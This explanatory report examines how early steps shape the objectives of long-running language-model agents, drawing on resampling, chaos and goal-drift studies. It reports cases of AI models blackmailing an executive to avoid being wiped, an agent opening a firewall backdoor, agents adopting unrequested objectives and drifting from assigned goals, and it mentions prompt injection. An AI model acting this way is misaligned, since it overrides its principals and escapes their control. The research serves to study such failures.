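# Path dependence and unpredictability of long-horizon objectives in reasoning agents

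## What does it mean for an agent's objective to depend on its path?

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, repeatedly calling a language model to decide what to do next. A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on its earlier steps, not only on its starting rules and present inputs. These agents are path dependent because the model reads its own earlier output before producing more, so a guess in the first minute can still affect the work hours later. Sometimes the guess changes only how the agent does its job, but sometimes it changes what job the agent is doing, which matters much more to anyone who tested the agent for an hour and then left it running for a week.

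### From a language model to an agent

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is; at zero, the program always picks the most likely token. The probability of a whole reply is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …, where each factor depends on all the tokens before it.

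*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a model reasons before naming the current British head of state. If it writes that the current year is 2021, it will probably name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it will probably name King Charles. The question is the same in both cases, and each answer follows from the year the model wrote. Replacing most other tokens with a likely alternative changes only the wording.

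This reasoning text, written before the answer, is called chain of thought. It forms part of the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next step: instructions, its own earlier output, the results of tools and any memory the program has retrieved. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, which Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call statelessness. An agent therefore has access to what it did an hour ago only if the surrounding software, usually called the scaffold, puts that text back into the context. The scaffold also supplies the tools. It runs any commands in the model's output, such as a web search or a piece of code, and adds the results to the context. Memory can be as simple as a file of notes that the agent writes and later rereads. In what follows, a run is one continuous episode of such work from the starting prompt to the end, including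 any memory the agent carries forward.

An agent's earlier steps can affect its later ones in several ways, most obviously through the transcript. If an agent deletes a folder at step 10, the folder will still be missing at step 400, even if the scaffold has since dropped step 10 from the context. Scaffolds drop material because a model can read only so much at once, and on long jobs they often replace the early transcript with a summary. Perrier and Bennett point out that an incomplete or altered history can lose or reverse earlier decisions. For example, if the summary omits a line forbidding changes to the customer database, the agent continues without that instruction.

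Perrier and Bennett go further and conclude that these systems lack the continuity and consistency we assume when we ascribe goals to an ordinary agent. One can accept their account of how these systems work without accepting this conclusion. A chess program has no real inner continuity either, yet we can predict its moves very well by assuming it is trying to win.

### Assigned, trained and adopted

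In this report, an agent's "objective" is roughly the outcome that best explains what its actions in a run are directed at. This definition leaves open whether the model wants anything.

Suppose a developer assigns an agent the objective of making a program's failing tests pass. The model also has trained dispositions, which are tendencies fixed in its weights to respond in certain ways to certain contexts. For example, it may tend to ask before deleting files, or to count a passing test as success however the pass came about. Two hours in, the agent writes in its notes that the failures all come from an outdated library and that the proper fix is to replace it everywhere. From then on, its actions are best explained as a migration project that nobody requested. The agent has adopted an objective along the way, though its weights have not changed. Its dispositions made such a note possible,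 but the error message it happened to open first may have determined which note it wrote.

Alignment researcher Seth Herd has listed seven sources from which a language-model agent can get its goals, and he restates most of them in *System 2 Alignment* (2025). The right-hand column of the table below shows how they correspond to the terms just introduced.

| Source | What it can contribute | Kind |
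|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | Habits of wanting and planning found in people's writing | Trained disposition |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Tendencies that earned approval or reward | Trained disposition |
| The developer's prompt | Standing instructions and limits | Assigned objective |
| The user's prompt | The task at hand | Assigned objective |
| Prompt injection | Commands that an outsider has hidden in a web page or email | Planted during the run |
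| Chain of thought | A goal reached by reasoning, such as keeping a plan from the humans who might stop it | Adopted during the run |
| Continual learning | A new reading of an old goal, as when "person" comes to cover any sentient entity | Adopted, possibly across runs |

A model can learn how goal-directed behaviour works during pretraining, though that row may look the strangest because the task is only to predict text, such as the next word of a web page. People's writing is full of characters and authors pursuing goals, and a model that predicts it well has learned how they behave. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from the nonprofit AI-safety laboratory LawZero, calls the result implicit agency, meaning that models act as though they had goals of their own. It opens with a case from a December 2025 preprint, in which researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their agents had connected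 to an outside address, in effect opening a backdoor in the company's firewall.

The sources in the table overlap. Reasoning can reach a goal only through associations that training put into the model, so no goal comes from the chain of thought alone. A goal adopted through reasoning can still conflict with the trained ones. In the discussion under *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* (September 2025), Herd gives the example of hunger strikers, who remain hungry but act on a goal they reached by reasoning. He argues that an agent needs only enough memory to retain its conclusions about its goals to do something similar over a long period. He also grants that models so far mostly do what their prompts tell them, which is a reason not to treat the seven possible sources as equally important. Continual learning, in which the agent keeps changing through its experience in use, has the shortest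 track record of the seven, and Herd returned to it in a series of posts in June 2026.

### What path dependence is not

A process can be random without being path-dependent. Each toss of a fair coin is unpredictable, but earlier tosses don't affect it, so the chance of heads is still one half after ten heads in a row. The political scientist Scott Page calls such processes independent. He wrote *Path Dependence* (2006) because he thought the term had become a fashionable way of saying that history matters, and he wanted to specify how it can matter. Similarly, an agent whose runs ended differently only because of a random choice at the last step would be unpredictable, but not path-dependent in any interesting way.

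Sensitivity to the prompt is different from path dependence. Changing a word in the instructions may make a model behave quite differently, but the cause is then the input, not anything that happened during the run. Page makes a similar distinction between sensitivity to initial conditions, where a deterministic rule amplifies a tiny difference in the starting point, and early path dependence, where early chance events change the probabilities of later outcomes without determining them. His example of the latter is common law, where courts tend to follow precedent but occasionally overturn it.

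Perrier and Bennett list randomness and sensitivity to wording as separate properties of language models. In an agent, the two combine. Sampling produces a small difference in the text, the scaffold feeds that text back as input, and the model responds differently because it is sensitive to wording. Two runs with identical prompts can therefore diverge. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the sampling, and runs can still diverge if, for example, a search engine returns its results in a different order.

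### Draws from an urn

The standard toy model of path dependence is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, return it with another of the same colour, and repeat this indefinitely.

If the first draw is red, the urn holds two reds and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. The expected final share of red is now 2/3 as well. To see why, take an urn with r red balls among n. With probability r/n the next draw is red and the share becomes (r + 1)/(n + 1); otherwise it becomes r/(n + 1). The weighted average of the two is

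(r/n) · (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) · r/(n + 1) = r/n,

which is the share we started from. The expected share therefore stays put on average, at every step and all the way to the end, and only actual draws move it. Before anyone has drawn a ball it is 1/2, and one red draw lifts it to 2/3. The chance that red ends up with more than half of the urn rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The same red draw from an urn with fifty balls of each colour would lift the expected share to 51/101, or about 0.505. Early draws matter more because they fall into an emptier urn.

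As the urn fills, the share of red balls settles near a fixed value. This value differs each time the experiment is repeated, perhaps 80% in one repetition and 63% in another. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Someone who knows the rules and the starting contents therefore cannot usefully predict where a particular urn will finish, although after seeing a few hundred draws they could predict it quite accurately.

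Page notes that the order of draws from this urn doesn't matter. Red, red, red, blue has probability 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · 1/5 = 1/20, and blue, red, red, red has probability 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4 · 3/5 = 1/20. Both sequences leave four reds and two blues, so the probabilities of later draws are also the same. He calls such processes "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path") because they depend on which events occurred but not on their order, and he reserves "path-dependent" for processes in which order can matter too. The definition at the head of this section covers both. Agents belong with the order-sensitive cases. Backing up a disk and then erasing it has a different result from erasing it and then backing it up. Reading a security policy before drafting a plan may also have a different effect from reading it afterwards, when the plan is already in the context.

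### One outcome or the long run

Page also distinguishes outcome dependence, where history affects the next outcome, from equilibrium dependence, where history affects the pattern that the process settles into in the long run. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. Page's Balancing Process changes one rule of the urn, so that each drawn ball goes back with a ball of the *opposite* colour. A red first draw then lowers the chance of red on the next draw to 1/3, but the share of red still approaches one half in every repetition.

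A self-reinforcing process can also end the same way every time. In another of Page's urns, drawing either colour makes that colour more likely next time, but brown balls multiply so much faster than maroon ones that brown always takes over. A strong enough trained disposition might dominate in the same way, and an assigned task that the scaffold repeats every few steps might pull the agent back as the balancing rule does. In either case, early deviations would occur but fade. Experiments on goal drift, the movement of an agent's behaviour away from its assigned objective, measure whether they do.

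If a process has finitely many states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other, then it has a single long-run distribution of outcomes, whatever happened early on. The last condition is called ergodicity, and *Path Dependence – A Foundational Concept for Historical Social Science*, a Stanford working paper, accordingly describes random path-dependent processes as "non-ergodic" in its abstract. Taken literally, this theorem seems to rule out long-run path dependence in a model with fixed weights and a limited context. Such a model has finitely many possible contexts, and if sampling gives every token some chance, each context can eventually follow any other.

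"Eventually" is too far off to matter in practice. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for 100,000 of them, there are 10 to the power of 500,000 full contexts, and no agent will run long enough for the average over them to be meaningful. Page himself notes that when the set of states is very large, the equilibrium can be so far off that it is useless as a prediction. Agents also act on a world outside their context, where some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

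### The quantity to follow

What one would like to know about a run in progress is how likely each possible ending is, given everything generated so far. This is the outcome distribution. Bigelow and colleagues define it token by token. Stop a reply at position t, consider each token w that the model might produce there, let the model finish the text many times from each, and record the endings. Write o(t, w) for the distribution of endings that follow w. The outcome distribution at t is then the average over the possible tokens:

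o(t) = Σ p(w | text so far) · o(t, w), summed over w.

Suppose that, in the head-of-state question, the model writes 2024 with probability 0.7 and 2021 with probability 0.3, and that its final answer is King Charles 95% of the time after 2024 and 10% after 2021. Just before the year appears, the probability of King Charles is 0.7 · 0.95 + 0.3 · 0.10 = 0.695. It rises to 0.95 if the model writes 2024 and falls to 0.10 if it writes 2021. A token or sentence at which the distribution over final answers changes this sharply is a fork. Bigelow and colleagues found many forks in the output of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, some of them at punctuation marks. As with the urn, the probability changes depending on what the model writes, but stays the same on average.

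We cannot tell how path-dependent a run is from the distribution over outcomes at its start. An agent that tosses a coin at its last step and an agent whose second sentence determines the outcome may both start at fifty-fifty. The first stays there until the end, while the second moves to nearly 100% on one side within seconds and remains there. Telling them apart requires tracking the distribution along the run. This takes a lot of compute even for a multiple-choice question, and for an agent's objective it also takes judgement because the outcomes have no predefined labels. Someone must decide whether a run finished the repair it was assigned, drifted into replacing the library, or pursued nothing in particular.

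Path dependence raises two questions for anyone who plans to rely on such agents. The first is why runs diverge, including which early differences change the distribution of outcomes and whether their effect grows, persists or fades. The second is how tightly tests can bound what runs will do, since tests sample the model's dispositions in contexts the tester thought of, while in a long deployment new contexts keep arising from the agent's own history.

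## How can one early step change where reasoning ends?

Researchers can restart a language model from any point in its own text to see which step changed where its reasoning ended. They call this resampling, and most of what we know about forks comes from it.

### Cutting a chain of reasoning and continuing it

Bigelow and colleagues, whose definition of the outcome distribution appears above, built the method in 2024 under the name Forking Paths Analysis. It has four steps:

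1. Have the model answer a question once, taking the likeliest token each time. This answer is the base path.
2. At each token of the base path, list every token to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%.
3. From each of those tokens, let the model finish the answer 30 times.
4. Have a second model extract the final answer from each continuation, and weight the counts by the probabilities of the tokens and continuations that led to them.

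This gives one outcome distribution per token. The lines plotting each possible answer's probability from the first token to the last are fairly level in most places and change abruptly at a fork.

To answer one question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until token 34, the most common ending was the right answer, Robin Tunney. At that token the model wrote "Mia", and from then on almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Continuations with "Robin" at the same token had quite different endings. After writing the wrong name, the model placed Sara in a film she never appeared in.

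To distinguish abrupt changes from small fluctuations, the team reduced each plot to a single curve showing the distance between the current outcome distribution and the one at the start. They then fitted a statistical model that detects abrupt changes, and counted a response as forked if the data favoured at least one change over none by more than nine to one. They ran about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

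| Task | Responses with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% |
| Writing a story towards one of two endings | 7% |
| School maths problems (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Multiple-choice algebra (AQuA) | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

Forks were common, but on most tasks, most responses had none. In most of those responses without forks, the model kept the same answer from beginning to end.

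These percentages cover only forks that appear along the base path. The team also estimated how likely ordinary sampling would be to complete a response without picking a token that leads to a very different outcome, meaning a shift about as large as from 50–50 to 92–8. Even a small risk at each token adds up: if each of 100 tokens carried a 2% chance of such a shift, only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of responses would avoid one. The measured averages ranged from 13% for the exam questions to 33% for algebra. The coin task averaged 20%, even though none of its base paths changed abruptly.

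### Many wobbles, few forks

Although the analysis used about a million tokens per response, 30 samples is still a small number. If the true share of an answer is p, an estimate from S samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/S). At p = 1/2, that is 9 percentage points for 30 samples and 1.6 points for 1,000. A curve built from 30 samples will therefore fluctuate even where the model's true outcome distribution is constant.

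Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tested how much of the jitter was real. They used 100 exam questions and two small models newer than GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. At every position, they drew 200 continuations per starting token, or 1,000 for two of the questions. With more samples, the curves became smooth except at a few forks, which stayed sharp. The disagreement between separate batches also shrank almost exactly as 1/√S, where S is the number of samples, as expected from pure sampling noise. Most of the small movements therefore came from the measurement, and the models were one token away from a different answer at only a handful of tokens.

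This regularity also lets the method use fewer samples. The new estimator first looks for abrupt changes, then averages over neighbouring positions between them. With Llama, this made 30 samples at every fourth token worth about 3.3 times as many. However, the smoothing did slightly worse than the raw counts at the largest forks, which are the ones we most want to find. The continuations were at most 1,536 tokens long, and the paper lists longer horizons, larger models and open-ended outcomes as untested, all of which would be involved in leaving an agent running for a week.

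### Which sentences carry the influence

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed reasoning sentence by sentence in *Thought Anchors*. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations from just after it and 100 from just before it.

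If the model simply writes the same thing again in other words, the comparison is uninformative. They therefore kept only those continuations in which the replacement sentence meant something different, as judged by a program that measures similarity of meaning. The importance of a sentence is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a)/q(a)), summed over answers a,

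where p is the distribution with the sentence replaced and q the distribution with it in place. If the two are the same, D is zero. If a sentence raises the chance of the right answer from 40% to 80%, and there is only one wrong answer, D is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack ("Wait, ...") scored higher than sentences that recall a fact or do a calculation. Calculations make up a third of the text. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, ranks calculations highest. The answer becomes available at the calculation, but by then an earlier plan has usually determined which calculation the model will do.

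In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 (110 in binary) needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations reaching the right answer, 19, steadily fell. In sentence 13 the model started converting the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply, although the model did not compute 19 until more than twenty sentences later.

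Ten problems and one model are a small base. The selection also favours forks, since the model was known to waver on all ten.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied decisions instead of maths and addressed a gap in the earlier method. Removing a sentence may have little effect if the model makes the same point later. They therefore removed the point each time it reappeared, counted the removals needed until it stopped reappearing, and compared only continuations that never contained it.

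The main test was a fictional scenario in which the model handles email for a company and learns that it will be wiped at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The test used 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Sentences that formed the plan stood out as influential, but sentences about the model's own survival did not. The survival sentences stopped reappearing after one to four removals, fewer than any other kind, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. In an even choice between two outcomes, that corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points.

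The team also pasted handwritten doubts into the reasoning, but this barely changed how often the models blackmailed anyone, and the models often ignored or soon overrode the doubts. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced a doubt of its own, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped. Anyone who studies path dependence by editing transcripts by hand will probably underestimate it.

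Influence can also build up gradually, without a fork. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model exam questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then added longer and longer pieces of it to a prompt that had no hint. Across 40 problems, the wrong answer usually became more likely little by little, with no single sentence responsible. A search for sudden jumps would miss this drift, which seems at least as relevant as forks to an agent that spends days reading its own notes.

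### Does a small difference grow exponentially?

Resampling shows that small differences can matter, but not how a difference travels through the model. For that, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, borrowed tools from physics. In a chaotic system, two states that start a tiny distance d(0) apart separate as

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt),

where λ, the maximal Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A positive λ means that small differences grow. Suppose λ were 0.1 per token. A difference of one millionth would then reach size 1 after ln(1,000,000)/0.1 ≈ 138 tokens. Starting with a difference ten times smaller would delay this by only ln(10)/0.1 ≈ 23 tokens, which is why better measurement buys so little extra foresight in chaotic systems.

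The three physicists took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and turned off random sampling. They shifted the numbers that represent the prompt by about as little as the hardware allows, then compared the model's internal states with and without the shift. In roughly 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes even shrank. Then, at some step, the difference caused the runs to choose different tokens. From then on, each run processed a different text, and the distance jumped to about its maximum and levelled off.

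This divergence is bounded and jump-like, unlike the smooth exponential growth in the formula. Exponential curves fitted the data poorly and gave no robust estimate of λ, so the paper suggests counting the tokens before the first difference instead. The runs are certainly sensitive to tiny changes, but "chaos" is a generous label because there is no growth rate for calculating when two runs will part, as there was in the 138-token example.

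Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's representation separately. The paper calculates how strongly each block can stretch a small change in its input. The largest stretching factor was above 1 for both kinds of block at every layer, so both can amplify a small change.

Normalization, which rescales a representation to a standard size, damps a perturbation. If an earlier block has inflated the representation, normalization shrinks the perturbation along with it. It also removes any part of the perturbation that only makes the representation larger. The abstract lists residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output, as stabilizing. In the detailed analysis, which I find more convincing, they carry perturbations forward, including the part that normalization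 removes. Overall, a perturbation grows over the first few layers, holds steady through the middle and shrinks in the last ones. The layer measurements looked much the same on a second model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, but the results on diverging text come only from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Limiting how far back the model could attend changed whether and when the runs diverged. When each token could attend only to itself, the perturbation could not spread and the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, the altered prompt left the window before it had changed a single token, so the runs stayed identical. With long windows, the runs diverged, but later than with very short ones.

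This suggests that an early difference in an agent's reasoning lasts only if it changes the text or the outside world before it leaves the context. A difference only in the model's internal states also disappears whenever the scaffold sends the same text to the model afresh, because the model recomputes those states from the text.

### The same prompt on different hardware

Computers round numbers, which can change a model's output even when nobody perturbs it on purpose. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1230 + 23.4 as 1250. Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, on an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model computes its token probabilities from a huge number of such sums, so adding in a different order changes them very slightly. This is harmless unless two tokens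 are nearly tied, in which case rounding can decide which one the model picks, even at temperature zero.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a near-tie between two possible next words. In one run, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, while in another "know" led by about six points. They ran the same prompts without random sampling on 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's outputs diverged on over 90% of problems in a standard maths set with a common 16-bit number format, but on only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

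Yet accuracy on that 500-problem set varied between set-ups by a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. Most of the changes in wording evidently did not affect the score, though some flipped answers may have cancelled out. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation was nine points. Each problem there is worth 3.3 points, so a few flipped answers are enough to cause that much variation. Response lengths on those problems varied by about 9,000 tokens. Models that answer without long reasoning varied much less, which fits a finding discussed later, that error-incoherence tends to grow as models reason for longer.

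The order of addition can change even on a single machine. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to parallel threads, whose order of execution can vary. Horace He quotes and rejects their explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article he wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. He notes that repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives the same bits every time, but the server's load changes. A busier server processes more requests together, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

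Horace He sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After he rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 outputs were identical throughout. In a speed test, the new version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard one.

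This source of divergence can be removed, with some tradeoff. Removing it makes a run repeatable, which is very useful for investigating what went wrong, but doesn't make the run predictable, because a slightly different prompt or search result can still lead the model to take the other branch.

### A different text is not yet a different objective

Queens is part of New York City, so where He's texts split, they differed in wording but agreed on the fact. Most of the evidence so far concerns wording or final answers, and we can't learn much from either about what an agent is pursuing.

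In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times with simulated tools that always behaved the same way. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. The order of tools was much more stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1, while the details passed to the tools, such as search terms, scored 0.69. Success was not significantly related to differences in those details, but it was related to differences in the choice of tools. Agents got 90% of runs right where the tool sequences were most alike, compared with 61% elsewhere.

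Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps. I wouldn't conclude much from this, since even the hard tasks averaged only about three tool calls.

How early runs diverge also varies by model. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions and found between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. Runs split at the second step on half the questions with Llama 3.1, but on only 4–6% with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong course.

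An early step may change where a single run ends. But a vote across runs fails only if most of them go wrong in the same way, and the cause is then more likely a shared disposition, or the question itself, than an accident along the path. Of Claude's errors, 61% came on questions where the agent was predictable, with its runs taking at most two different routes.

The agent described earlier was supposed to make some failing tests pass, and it wrote a note saying that an outdated library should be replaced everywhere. To test whether the note was a fork in objectives, researchers can restart the agent many times from just before the note and many times from just after it, always with a fresh copy of the files, as in ordinary resampling. In each run, someone else then gets the tests to pass by a different route. An agent that is still pursuing the repair should now stop, because the tests already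 pass, while an agent that has adopted the migration will go on replacing the library. If, say, 5% of the restarts from before the note carry on and 70% of those from after it do, the note was a fork in objectives. If nearly all the restarts in both groups stop, the note changed only the plan.

The twist is needed because a plan and an objective usually produce the same actions until circumstances arise in which they call for different ones. Runs can also reach the same objective by different routes, or diverge and later settle into similar behaviour, as some long conversations between models do.

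Of the studies described here, the blackmail experiment by Macar and colleagues comes closest to such a measurement. It examines a consequential decision and finds sentences that shift the outcome. But its six outcome categories, which run from explicit blackmail to acceptance, describe the model's actions, not its objectives. The model could write a threatening email to survive, to protect the company's old strategy, which the incoming system was going to change, or simply because the story in the prompt seemed to be heading there.

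The weak effect of the survival sentences is some evidence against the first of these readings. It doesn't rule that reading out, because the prompt told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and that instruction stayed in the context no matter how many sentences the researchers removed. The researchers call the result suggestive rather than definitive, because a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

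One could extend the experiment by restarting the model just after the planning sentence, in a version where the company has already called off the wipe. If the model still sends the threat, survival is a poor explanation for it. Even then, the result would cover a single reply, whereas the note about the library matters only if the agent is still acting on it hours later.

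## Why do early deviations persist?

A coding agent that has written "replace the library everywhere" in its notes rereads that line before every later step. A model that predicts text treats the line as evidence about what kind of agent is doing the work, and tends to continue as that kind of agent. We can calculate how far this effect could carry a deviation using a toy model in which the agent has only two possible characters.

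### A mixture of two characters

Many researchers think of a language model that has only been pretrained as a simulator that can continue text in the voice of any character in its training data. G. and Lindsey (2026) start from this view in *From Simulation to Enaction*, but they argue that later training changes the model. Suppose an agent is a mixture of two such characters. Character A pursues the assigned objective and has a weight of 99%, while character B has a competing aim and a weight of 1%. The agent's probability of writing any given sentence is the weighted average of the two characters' probabilities. B uses the phrase "the real priority here" in 30% of its sentences, and A uses it in 10%.

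After each sentence, Bayes' rule gives the new weights. The odds for B start at 1 to 99. A sentence with the phrase multiplies them by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and a sentence without it multiplies them by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If the first sentence has the phrase, the odds rise to 3 to 99, which is a weight of 3/102, or 2.9%. If the second has it too, they rise to 9 to 99, a weight of 8.3%.

Each phrase makes the next one more likely, so one might expect the agent to slide gradually towards B. On average, it stays where it is. The agent writes the phrase with probability 0.99 · 0.10 + 0.01 · 0.30 = 0.102. B's weight then rises to 2.94%, and otherwise it falls to 0.78%, which gives an average of

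0.102 · 2.94% + 0.898 · 0.78% = 1%.

The expected share of red balls in the Pólya urn also stays constant. But an urn can settle at any share, while the mixture always ends near one of two extremes. Over a long run, either the phrase appears in close to 10% of sentences and B's weight approaches 0, or it appears in close to 30% and B's weight approaches 1. B's average weight across runs remains 1%, so its weight approaches 1 in about 1% of runs. In those runs, the climb from 1% to 99% takes about 60 sentences. Most early deviations fade, and B's weight ever reaches one half in at most 2% of runs. Some of those runs still return to A.

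Choosing between A and B by lottery before the first sentence, with a 1% chance of B, would produce exactly the same distribution of texts as the mixture. The two set-ups differ only when someone else writes part of the text. If an agent drew A in the lottery, pasting five telltale phrases into its transcript would not change its character. In the mixture, the text alone determines the weights, so the same five phrases raise B's weight to 243/342, or 71%. If every run begins with them, 71% of runs end up wholly B.

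Altered sampling also changes B's average weight. At temperature zero, the agent always writes the more likely kind of sentence, the one without the phrase, so B's weight falls at every step. Even an agent that started at 99% B would be mostly A after 19 sentences. Selecting among drafts can raise the average instead. If the scaffold requests two drafts of each sentence and keeps one with the phrase whenever it can, B's average weight rises from 1% to 1.2% after one sentence and keeps rising.

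### Where real models depart from the mixture

Something like this shift in weights happens in real models. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to text in the voice of a character that its prompt hadn't mentioned. The model assigned very low probability to the opening tokens. Over the next several dozen tokens, the probabilities rose towards those of a model that had the character in its prompt from the start. The paper interprets this as weight moving from the model's usual assistant character to the new one.

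Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a two-character model to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. They filled Llama's context with up to 128 questions, each answered as someone with, for example, psychopathic traits would answer it, and measured how likely Llama was to answer the next question the same way. As the number of examples grew, this probability rose slowly, then suddenly, then levelled off. The two-character model also produces this S-shaped curve, because equal steps in the logarithm of the odds form an S when converted into probabilities.

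In the real model, though, each further example counted for less. The evidence from N examples grew as N^(1 − α), where α is fitted to the data. If α were 0.5, a hundred examples would count as much as ten do in the simple mixture. With this correction, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data left out of the fit. An agent's hundredth suspicious sentence should therefore matter much less than its first.

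The constant average, which statisticians call the martingale property, may also fail. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck et al., 2024) defined the property for language models. Given the text so far, the model's prediction for the next item must equal its prediction for any later item. The paper found violations on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its previous answers. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then stabilized, so a model's own text can push it in a consistent direction without outside influence, at least for a short while. The later stability is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove that it holds.

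The mixture also treats a sentence the same way whoever wrote it, but G. and Lindsey found that chat models respond differently to their own text. They had five models read their own and each other's answers, and measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. Every model was most confident when reading its own answers. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. This may partly explain why handwritten doubts had so little effect in the blackmail experiment described earlier.

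G. and Lindsey also found that when a pretrained Llama model generated text at temperature 1, its entropy stayed roughly flat along the text. At lower temperatures it declined, because each predictable token made the following ones more predictable. Developers who lower the temperature to make an agent steadier may therefore also make it more likely to stick with whatever it started doing.

Mistakes can persist for a similar reason. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as the words came up. If a model made errors independently at a rate of 1% per step, half of its runs would still be flawless after 69 steps. Qwen3-32B was the best model tested, but fewer than half of its runs were flawless by step 15. To find out why, the researchers put a chosen share of wrong totals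 into the history. With the same list and instructions, models were less accurate at step 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

In the mixture view, a history full of errors gives more weight to a careless character. Reasoning helps because the model can look the numbers up again and ignore the earlier errors. An agent that has lost track of its objective can likewise reread its instructions if they are still in the context, but it must then decide whether to follow them or the history that came after them.

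### Drift in a simulated fund

Much later work on goal drift builds on an experiment by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. An agent manages investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, assigns it the objective of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent reads the news and trades shares. The shares fall into two groups, each of which serves one objective and works against the other. Emails and articles put pressure on the agent to pursue the objective it wasn't assigned, but never instruct it to switch.

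The main measure, drift through action, compares how the agent spends its budget under pressure with how it spends it in a baseline run without pressure. If it puts 80% of its money into the right shares in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. A second measure, drift through inaction, counts wrong shares the agent should have sold but kept. Both range from 0 to 1, and the team averaged them over 20 seeds (versions of the simulation with different random events).

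All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the objective. Drift through action reached 0.51 to 0.93 when the objective was profit, but only 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Coding agents also seem to drift more readily in one direction, towards values they acquired in training. Adding that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and instructing it to ignore the other goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

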